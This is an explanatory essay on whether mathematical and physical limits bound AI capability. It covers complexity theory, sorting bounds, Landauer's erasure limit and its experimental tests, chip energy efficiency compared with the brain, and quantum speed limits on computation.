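# Which formal and physical limits actually bound what machines can do

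## What does it take for a theorem to limit a machine?

Some results in physics and mathematics show that certain things are impossible. No signal travels faster than light, and no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether that program will ever stop. An AI system is a program running on a physical machine, so such results apply to it as they do to any other computer. People have argued for decades about how much these results limit AI. Some writers hold that mathematics or physics keeps AI near the human level, or at least not far above it. Others answer that no known theorem does so.

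People who appeal to limits make different claims. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human understanding is not computation. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), argues that human brains have already reached a physical limit and that digital hardware is close to its own. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate that a superintelligence running on present-day chips would need far more power than the United States can generate, though they do not think such a machine is impossible in principle. The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that designing better minds is too hard for a machine to bootstrap itself almost instantly. The AI researcher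 Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, includes physical law and computational complexity among his reasons to doubt runaway growth.

Only Penrose and Dettmers argue for anything like a ceiling at the human level. Naam and Walsh mainly dispute how fast machines will improve. Naam accepts that people could build digital minds, and Walsh predicted that within 30 or 40 years machines would outperform the best people at most cognitive tasks.

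The replies vary as much. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that the case from complexity depends on a chain of premises, nearly all of them doubtful. A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do. David Chalmers, answering Penrose in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, observes that a mind running on a formal system should expect to be unable to see that the system is consistent. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) answers talk of a hardware wall by arguing that today's chips are vastly underused. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, but grant that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

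Almost everyone in this dispute accepts the theorems but disagrees about what they cover. A reader needs a few concepts from computer science to judge that.

### Algorithms, growth and hardness

An algorithm is a finite list of steps, each simple enough for a machine to carry out without judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing gave this idea an exact form, now known as the Turing machine. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines the next move. Every known algorithm can run on a Turing machine, so theorems about Turing machines carry over to ordinary computers. The symbols can be bits. A bit is either 0 or 1, so n bits have 2ⁿ possible settings.

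No algorithm can answer certain questions. The rest differ in how much computation they require. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that this too is a property of the problem itself, with some functions easy to compute and others intrinsically hard. Computer scientists measure the amount of computation by how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input, such as the number of cities on a route or names in a list. Growth is polynomial if the steps never exceed some multiple of a fixed power of n, such as n³. It is exponential if each increase of n by one multiplies the steps by a fixed number greater than one.

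| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Time for 2ⁿ steps, at a billion a second | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps less when the number of steps a task takes grows quickly with its input size, n. If a task takes n³ steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs ten times as large in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same speedup only raises the largest manageable input from n = 50 to about n = 60.

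Big-O notation is the shorthand for such statements. An algorithm runs in O(n²) time if there are two fixed numbers, c (the constant factor) and n₀, such that it takes at most c × n² steps on every input of size n₀ or larger. The definition sets no upper limit on c or n₀. This makes the statement asymptotic, meaning that it holds once the input is large enough but doesn't specify how large that is.

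The textbook OpenDSA gives the examples of a polynomial algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps and an exponential one that takes 1.001ⁿ. The exponential algorithm takes fewer steps for every n from 2 up to about 1.4 million. By then both step counts have more than 600 digits, so no computer will ever run either algorithm at the sizes where the polynomial one is faster. Such cases are rare. Nearly all known polynomial algorithms have a power of four or less, according to OpenDSA, and few exponential ones grow as slowly as 1.001ⁿ. The distinction between polynomial and exponential is therefore a decent guide in practice, despite the exceptions.

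P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Heinold's course notes illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where a tricky puzzle may take half an hour to solve but a finished grid takes only a minute to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for all of them. One such problem is SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. 3-SAT is the same question for formulas built from clauses of at most three terms. Other NP-hard problems are finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities and packing a bag with the most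 valuable goods it can carry.

Nobody knows whether NP-hard problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that P is smaller than NP as a conjecture, and it remains one in December 2026. Most specialists believe it, but a conjecture that researchers rely on can still be false, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be an example. This 1999 conjecture holds that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case, and researchers derived many further hardness results from it. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI produced in 2026. A refutation would undermine any argument about AI that treats the hypothesis as a firm limit, but it would leave P versus NP open, because a running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still faster than every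 polynomial.

It also matters which inputs a result describes. A worst-case bound applies to the hardest input of a given size and leaves open how the other inputs behave. The average case is performance over inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, shows how much the two can differ. Simple versions need about 500 billion comparisons for the worst possible list of a million items, which takes over eight minutes at a billion comparisons a second. On a list of that size in random order, they average about 25 million comparisons, which takes a fortieth of a second. Gwern points out that programmers often prefer quicksort to merge sort, which has a better worst case, because quicksort usually finishes sooner. They do have to watch for an attacker who deliberately supplies lists that make it slow.

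### Four tests

A result may cover every physical machine or only a model of one. The speed of light constrains any machine that could be built. Complexity theory is nearly as general, but it comes with a condition. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is.*, wants to use hard problems as boxes that no intelligence can escape, provided that the machine obeys the principles of computers people currently know how to design. Quantum computers already show why this condition matters, since a proof about classical machines need not hold for them. Estimates based on today's chips apply most narrowly. Stiefel and Coggan acknowledge this and suggest other kinds of hardware as a way around the limits they estimate.

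How far a theorem limits a machine also depends on whether it covers every instance, the worst one, or an average. Penrose's favourite example of something no computer can do is Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm decides this for every equation. But some cases are easy, since x² = 4 has a whole-number solution and x² = 2 has none, and Penrose himself allows that algorithms may settle particular cases. Machines may also be able to handle particular instances of NP-hard problems. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that a solver may exploit some regularity in the instance, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether. Walsh concedes much of this, but adds that good heuristics have limits too. A result about the average over every conceivable problem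 may also have little bearing on the problems people actually face.

A limit can be real and still be so far off that no machine will reach it, so it matters at what size or scale the limit starts to constrain machines. Arguments from physical law tend to be weakest on this point. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limits of intelligence, and equally little reason to suppose that those limits lie far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits ranging from the speed of light to Gödel's theorem, but admit that their table does not easily yield predictions about concrete feats, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Such predictions require numerical estimates.

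Finally, a theorem supports a ceiling at the human level only if it limits machines more than people. Most appeals to complexity do badly on this test. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, notes that if P differs from NP, the restriction plausibly applies to brains as well as to electronic computers. To outdo people, a machine would need better heuristics than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson similarly argues that people succeed at mathematics because they have useful heuristics and normally don't care about arbitrary mathematical questions. Nothing in that explanation is specific to brains. Adams grants that his hard problems limit people too, so his argument is about what no intelligence can do, not about the gap between people and machines.

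Penrose is the exception, since he claims a real asymmetry between human minds and computers. If he is right, his argument meets a requirement that the others do not.

Optimists about human understanding sometimes make the opposite mistake. They infer that a person could eventually follow anything a machine works out, because people and computers can both carry out any algorithm given unlimited time and paper. But two systems that are equal in principle can still differ enormously in practice. Gwern replies that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might perhaps come to understand human civilization, but no such ant will ever exist.

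### A small case: sorting

Sorting is a good test case because the theorem is short and undisputed. A method must sort n different items in unknown order, and its only operation is to compare two items to find which is larger. The items could be in any of n! orders (n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n), and the method must tell these orders apart. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. So 2ᵏ must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂(n!), which is close to n × log₂ n for large n.

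Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. Because each comparison has two outcomes, 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹ orders, or about 2.1 million, so no method can guarantee to sort ten items with fewer than 22. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort comes close to this bound, so even a more intelligent machine could improve on it only slightly if it also sorted by comparing pairs of items.

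A machine can sort without comparing items, as radix sort does. Given a million different nine-digit numbers, it deals them into ten piles by their last digit, gathers the piles in order while keeping the order inside each, and repeats this for every digit up to the first. The list is sorted after nine rounds, or nine million placements. The theorem is still true, but it covers only methods that sort by comparison. Radix sort is less general than comparison sorting, since the items must have digits or something like them, and longer numbers take more rounds. A much weaker bound holds whatever operations are allowed. Every method has to look at each item at least once, because an unread number could belong anywhere.

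The n log n bound on comparison sorting is unusual because it holds not only in the worst case but also on average, if all orders are equally likely. Real lists seldom meet that condition. They often arrive partly sorted, and Timsort, which looks for stretches already in order, can sort a nearly sorted list with little more than n comparisons.

The bound matters only at scales far beyond everyday use, since a computer making a billion comparisons a second finishes 18.5 million in about a fiftieth of a second. It also applies to people. Sorting a shuffled pack of 52 cards purely by comparing two at a time takes a person or a computer at least 226 comparisons in the worst case. Most people deal the cards into suits first, which is the beginning of a radix sort. The computer makes 226 comparisons in under a quarter of a microsecond, while a person takes minutes, and the difference is entirely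 in the constant factor.

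## How much energy must a computation use?

Every step a computer performs takes some energy, including each comparison in that sorting example. Physics sets a minimum for erasing information, but not for comparing, adding or multiplying. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed this minimum in 1961. A machine that erases one bit must on average release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of its surroundings in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, whereas lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits concern how fast a machine can run, which the Landauer limit does not restrict.

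### Erasing one bit

The argument relies only on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system never falls on average. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W. Suppose a memory is a single particle that can sit in either of two identical wells, the left representing 0 and the right 1.

1. Before the erasure the particle is equally likely to be in either well. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
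2. Erasing means applying one fixed procedure that leaves the particle in the left well, wherever it started. Only one state remains, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. The memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must have risen by at least as much.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

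The kT ln 2 minimum applies only if the procedure is the same for both starting positions and the two wells are alike. A machine with a second record of the bit could read it and move the particle only when necessary, which requires no minimum energy, but it would still have to erase the record. If the left well is wider, settling the particle there takes less than kT ln 2 of energy, though this reduction disappears once the machine has to return the particle to the narrower well. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with a silica bead in unequal wells like these.

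Ordinary logic routinely erases information. A NOT gate loses none, because its output determines its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the inputs are two random bits, the output is 0 three times out of four and carries only 0.81 bits of information. The gate has discarded the other 1.19 bits, so it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The same calculation works for whole programs. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum energy a program must use by subtracting the information in its output from the information in its input and multiplying the difference by kT ln 2. When the program fits a straight line to data, nearly all of this energy goes to erasing the data afterwards. A million data points, each a pair of 16-bit numbers, hold at most 32 million bits, so the minimum is no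 more than 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

### Testing the limit

For half a century nobody could test any of this, because the heat is too slight to measure directly. Physicists eventually found that they could calculate the heat a microscopic particle gives off by filming its path, if they know the forces on it.

A group in Lyon ran the first test in 2012, described in Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), *Information and thermodynamics*. A laser held a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. The beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart, ten thousand times a second, which gave the bead two wells. The barrier between them began at more than 8 kT, high enough that the bead would cross on its own only about once in 50 minutes. The team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, used the drag of the water to push the bead into the left well, and raised the barrier again. The more slowly they pushed,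 the less heat the bead gave off. A curve through the results levels off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. But each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT, and the average excludes the few per cent of runs in which the bead ended up in the wrong well.

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) got rid of the failures. They steered a smaller particle with electric fields that a computer updated every hundredth of a second, and they kept a barrier of 13 kT between the wells except during the erasure itself. Extrapolated to very slow erasure, the work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but didn't tilt the wells, so the particle ended up on either side at random and no information was lost. That took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the more persuasive result because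 it ties the work to merging two states into one rather than to moving the barrier.

Some individual runs in both experiments took less energy than the limit, because random kicks from the water sometimes do part of the work and Landauer's principle applies only to the average. The energy figures from both experiments include only the energy exchanged with the particle. The laser that lit Jun's particle had a power of 5 milliwatts, so over a 15-second cycle it emitted more than 10¹⁹ times the energy that erasing the bit required.

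### Why speed costs extra

Reaching the limit takes infinitely long. The memory has to stay in equilibrium with its surroundings throughout, as Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, explain, and anything done in a finite time disturbs that equilibrium. For a bead in water the reason is plain friction. Pushing it the same distance twice as fast takes twice the force, and so twice the work. The average cost of an erasure that lasts a time τ is then

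W = kT × (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B depends on the device. For the Lyon bead B was about 8 seconds. An erasure lasting ten seconds therefore cost about 1.5 kT, or twice the limit, and the formula gives almost 9 kT for one lasting a second.

Smaller or faster memories do much better. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) store a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating cantilever in air. For this device B is about 4 milliseconds, and simple protocols get within 1% of the limit in roughly a fifth of a second. The formula breaks down when the erasure takes less than about 2 milliseconds, because heat can't escape in time. The memory warms up as its two states merge, and the minimum work rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, before counting the extra work needed for speed. For shorter erasures, the work grows more slowly than the formula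 predicts, provided the protocol is good. The team used a neural network to search for protocols, and for an erasure lasting one vibration it found one that needed a quarter of the work of the simple version.

The extra energy needed to compute faster depends on how far the parts of the memory have to move and how much friction they meet, so no single figure applies to all machines.

### Computing without erasing

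If erasure is the only operation with a minimum energy requirement, a computer that never erases anything has no minimum. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that such a computer could carry out any computation. For example, a reversible version of the AND gate keeps its two inputs and writes the result onto a third bit that starts at 0. Running the gate again returns the third bit to 0.

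A long computation leaves a lot of unneeded data in memory, and erasing it would use up all the energy the machine had saved. Bennett's solution was to run the computation forwards, copy the answer onto blank memory, and then run every step backwards. The backward run returns the memory holding the unneeded data to blanks without erasing it. Landauer's limit then applies only to the bits of the answer, when they are eventually erased to reuse the memory, and not to the steps that produced them.

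Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prove that a machine can copy any amount of information onto blank memory for almost no energy, not counting the energy needed to prepare that memory. Once the machine has to reuse its memory, it can learn at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps, and it needs enough memory to record all of them. In 1989 he showed how to trade time for memory by saving a few checkpoints and recomputing the stretches in between. For a computation of about a million steps, the simplest scheme needs 21 checkpoints instead of a million records, but it takes about 7 billion steps. Schemes with more checkpoints take less time. Reversible logic also does not reduce the B/τ term. Each step must still be slow to dissipate little energy, so a reversible machine would need a great many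 slow parts to match the speed of a few fast ones.

The physics is sound. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing anything and dissipated far less than kT ln 2. Useful hardware is harder to build. The usual approach is adiabatic logic, which changes voltages gradually and returns the charge to the power supply, whereas an ordinary circuit loses the energy as heat. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) presents it as a prospect as conventional logic fast approaches its practical limits. A start-up, Vaire Computing, reported a test chip in 2025 that recovered part of the energy in its circuits. But engineers would have to redesign their devices substantially to keep the signals in step, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Limits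 to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Stiefel and Coggan doubt that reversible machines could ever run at the speeds AI needs. No one has yet built a working reversible processor that does, and the big AI systems run on ordinary chips that erase at every step.

### How far above the limit are AI chips?

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 700 watts. It therefore uses 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is 250 million times the Landauer limit. By Nvidia's specifications, the later B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations a second on 1,000 watts, which lowers the ratio to about 150 million.

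That ratio compares a whole arithmetic operation with the erasure of a single bit, but an operation on an ordinary chip erases far more than one bit. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every operation it completes in one clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch, which is typical, each switch accounts for about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 17,000 times the limit. Much of the energy doesn't go into arithmetic. By the same paper's figures, fetching one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 500 times as much energy as multiplying it, so designers try to have chips use each number many times after fetching it.

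Published estimates of the gap for language models differ even more. These models write text in tokens, chunks of about three or four characters. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, take 1.8 joules as the typical energy used per token. They estimate that choosing a token involves about 12 bits, multiply by the Landauer limit, and conclude that current hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, uses a similar figure of about a joule per token but finds a gap of about 10⁸. He assumes that a digital chip erases 16 bits in every operation. A model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training) needs about 130 billion operations per token, so it erases about 2 trillion bits. That is about 10¹¹ times the 12 bits in the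 first estimate, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two gaps.

| What the calculation treats as unavoidable | Minimum per token | Gap from current use |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing 12 bits (Litowitz and colleagues) | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Moving a million parts of an analogue network (Tkachenko) | 10⁻¹⁴ J | 10¹⁴ |
| Erasing 16 bits in every operation (Tkachenko) | 10⁻⁸ J | 10⁸ |
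| The same operations on the best conventional transistors (from Ho and colleagues) | 4 × 10⁻⁴ J | 2,000 |

These figures can all be right. A machine could approach the 12-bit figure only by using Bennett's kind of computing to produce each token without erasing any intermediate results. Improving chips by a factor of 10¹⁹ would require such a machine, and nobody knows how to build one.

For the analogue network in the table, Tkachenko imagines a neural network as a physical object in which something like a spring ties each layer of values to the layer before. Someone sets the inputs, the network settles, and its resting position is the answer. Since it has only one resting position for each set of inputs, it never stores a bit that it would have to erase. If the inputs change slowly enough, the computation uses no energy. At its highest working speed, the network uses about kT of energy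 for each value in its widest layer.

Learning, by contrast, takes a few kT per parameter however slowly it happens, because each parameter has to move to a new value that stands out from thermal noise. For a model with 671 billion parameters, this is still only about a hundred-millionth of a joule for all of training. These bounds are for an ideal device, and Tkachenko tested them in simulation on a network with 20 hidden units that recognizes handwritten digits. His analysis leaves out attention, a central component of language models, and the energy needed to hold the parameters in place after training.

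### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Nearly all processors use CMOS, the standard way of building logic from transistors, and CMOS can't get close to the Landauer limit. A transistor keeps its state behind an energy barrier, and heat can carry it over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) at each attempt. With a barrier of kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, that probability is one half, so the transistor can't hold its state reliably. With a barrier of 40 kT, it is about 4 in 10¹⁸. CMOS circuits also dissipate most of the barrier energy as heat every time they switch.

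Ho and colleagues therefore put the minimum energy for a reliable switch at between 10 and 350 times the Landauer limit. They multiply this by the number of switches in one operation on 4-bit numbers, somewhere between 30 and 3,000, and add the energy needed to charge the wires, which probably accounts for most of the energy used in modern chips. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ such operations per joule, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure is about 200 times better than the H100 and 130 times better than the B200. Ho and colleagues say that the remaining improvement could be anything from 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

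The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and the B200 roughly kept to that trend. At that pace a 200-fold gain takes 21 years, so chips like the H100 would reach their efficiency limit in the early 2040s. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses the 200-fold figure for the present kind of chip. It puts the total possible gain at about a millionfold for technology that approaches the Landauer limit, or more if reversible computing works.

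Engineers may well reach this limit within a working lifetime, but it is still high. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the limit, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ operations, roughly ten billion times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

### Stiefel and Coggan's argument

Stiefel and Coggan think that superintelligence on present-day hardware would need far more power than is available. They start with the 12 watts a human brain uses and multiply by 2.7 × 10¹³, their estimate of how many times less efficient chips are than brains. They then multiply by 8 billion, because they want the machine to outdo humanity as a whole, and by 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 45 million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that only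 has to outdo one person would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times what American power stations can generate.

Stiefel and Coggan's totals depend almost entirely on the factor of 2.7 × 10¹³, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. To simulate ten million neurons for one second, the project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, get 2.7 gigawatts, and divide by 12 watts. Then they multiply by 30,000, because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time. The division gives 2.3 × 10⁸, not the 9 × 10⁸ they state, so their totals are four times too high, but they are so large that the error doesn't change the conclusion.

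The main problem is that this factor measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology on a digital chip. A supercomputer simulating the electric currents through every transistor of a pocket calculator would use vastly more energy than the calculator to add two numbers, but that wouldn't show that supercomputers are bad at addition. Sandberg (2016) argued years earlier, in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, that an AI designed from scratch can work directly with high-level representations, so its energy use need have little to do with the energy required to imitate billions of firing neurons.

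Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy neurons, but they insist that it has to do the same amount of computation, and they guess that dropping the biological detail would save a factor of a thousand at most. Even with that full saving, matching a single human brain would take about 320 gigawatts. All the AI in the United States ran on about 7 gigawatts in 2024, based on electricity figures from Litowitz and colleagues. If any of that AI did something that takes a person serious thought, the estimate is badly wrong.

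A rough comparison with the brain supports the same conclusion. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about 53 tokens, and in that minute a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules, or 23 joules per token. A language model uses one or two joules per token. The comparison is too favorable to the model if it writes pages of hidden reasoning for each useful sentence, or if the person is thinking about something harder, but neither correction approaches a factor of 10¹³.

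If the factor were right, better chips wouldn't be enough, since a 200-fold improvement covers only about two of the thirteen orders of magnitude. Better software might cover more. Litowitz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a fixed level of language-model performance fell a thousandfold between November 2021 and late 2024, though part of the drop came from competition reducing profits, which saves no energy.

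### What the brain proves

The brain is the best evidence of what physics allows. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), which otherwise repeats the earlier estimate, says the brain runs on about 20 watts. If engineers built hardware as efficient as a brain, Stiefel and Coggan's most demanding machine, three times as capable as 8 billion people, would need 480 gigawatts. That is 40% of American generating capacity, but no law of physics rules it out.

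The same point came up when a forum post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, argued that the Landauer limit and diminishing returns to computing power would together make ever larger models too expensive. One reply observed that a person's brain uses only about 3 megawatt-hours by the age of 20, or a few hundred dollars' worth of electricity. The author objected that evolution had already done much of the design work and stored the result in the genome. That is true, so the 3 megawatt-hours covers running and teaching a good design but not finding one. Copying a finished design, however, takes little energy. Another reply noted that a machine 10,000 times less efficient than a brain could still run for less than the minimum wage in many countries. At American industrial prices, it would use about $15 of electricity an hour.

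None of this shows that the brain is the best possible design, which it would have to be if, as Dettmers claims, brains have reached a physical limit. The closest support for his claim here is *Brain Efficiency*, another forum post, which estimates that the brain's wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy to send signals. But the estimate takes the layout of the wiring as given, and the post treats the layout's efficiency as a separate question. Even with efficient wires, a brain could use far more signals than a thought requires.

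### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed only a limited amount of it. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect this to become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. They point out that fossil and nuclear power add new heat, whereas solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway. Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat off the Earth, but heat can leave only by radiation in a vacuum, so the machines would need enormous radiators.

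Zhu and Zhu name no threshold, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The Earth warms by about one degree Celsius for every 1.2 watts per square metre of steady extra heating. Over its whole surface, one degree of warming therefore takes about 600 terawatts, which is roughly 30 times humanity's present energy use and enough to run 30 trillion human brains at 20 watts each. The highest projection that Litowitz and colleagues cite for American AI in 2028 averages 37 gigawatts, which would have to double 14 times to reach 600 terawatts. At one doubling every two to three years, the rate they give for AI's electricity demand, that would take roughly 30 to 40 years, so "the coming decades" is not absurd. This assumes that growth never slows and that all the power comes from fossil fuels or reactors.

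## How fast and how dense could a computer be?

Physicists have proposed limits on how fast a machine can run and how much it can store, based on the energy it contains and the space it takes up. These limits are extremely high, at around 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of matter. The speed of light is a much more immediate constraint, and engineers already design chips and data centres around it.

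### Bremermann's limit

In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no computer or living thing can process more than mc²/h bits a second, where m is its mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). For one kilogram this comes to 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, which he rounded up to 2 × 10⁵⁰. He used "processing" a bit to mean sending it through a channel inside the machine, for example from memory to the arithmetic unit.

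His argument has four steps.

1. A machine has to represent information physically, for example by which of several energy levels it occupies.
2. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to use for this.
3. Measuring an energy within a time Δt leaves an error of at least h/Δt, so the machine can't tell apart levels that are closer together than that.
4. It does best to divide its energy into portions of size h/Δt and use each portion for one bit. That gives mc²Δt/h bits in a time Δt.

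The third step misreads Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted the idea that an accurate energy measurement must take a long time. Critics also objected that Bremermann overlooked quantum states that share the same energy. Bremermann himself had acknowledged that his argument "does not penetrate all the ramifications of the problem".

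### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), gave the limit a firmer basis by considering how fast a system can change rather than how fast anyone can measure it. A computer has to move between states that can be reliably told apart, which in quantum mechanics means orthogonal states. They proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state orthogonal to its present one. It can therefore flip between two states at most 4E/h times a second. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that, or about 3 × 10³³ changes a second for each joule.

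The proof is short. A quantum state combines components with different energies Eₙ, and their weights pₙ add up to 1. Each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one has two parts, the sum of pₙ cos xₙ and minus the sum of pₙ sin xₙ, where xₙ = 2πEₙt/h. The two states are orthogonal only if both sums are zero. For every x of zero or more,

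cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Averaging this over the components, with both sums set to zero, leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

An older bound depended on the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Since the spread can be as large as you like for a given average, that bound alone allowed unlimited speed. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the spread and average bounds and showed that some states reach the limit exactly when the spread equals the average.

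*Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) estimates gate energies from the running times of jobs and concludes that gates in existing quantum computers approach the quantum speed limit. This counts only the energy of the interaction that performs the gate. A gate lasting 20 nanoseconds needs about 8 × 10⁻²⁷ joules, so a machine can be at the limit and still be slower than an ordinary chip. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), biological information processing, including the brain's, runs far below the limit, with photosynthesis as an exception.

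### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied the theorem to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the energy among more logic gates does not change the total rate, because each gate slows down in proportion.

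No one could build this machine. To use all its energy, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and removing them produces heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun.

His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and the electrical forces between particles did the computing, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

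Later work has weakened the argument that the theorem limits computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer that performs any number of gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states. Its clock occupies a broad range of steps at once, like a long wave travelling down a line of gates. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the gates still happen in the right order. A broader wave has less energy, so the number of operations per second for a given energy has no upper bound. However, making such a machine faster in absolute terms would require ever stronger forces between its parts, and nobody knows whether the design would tolerate noise.

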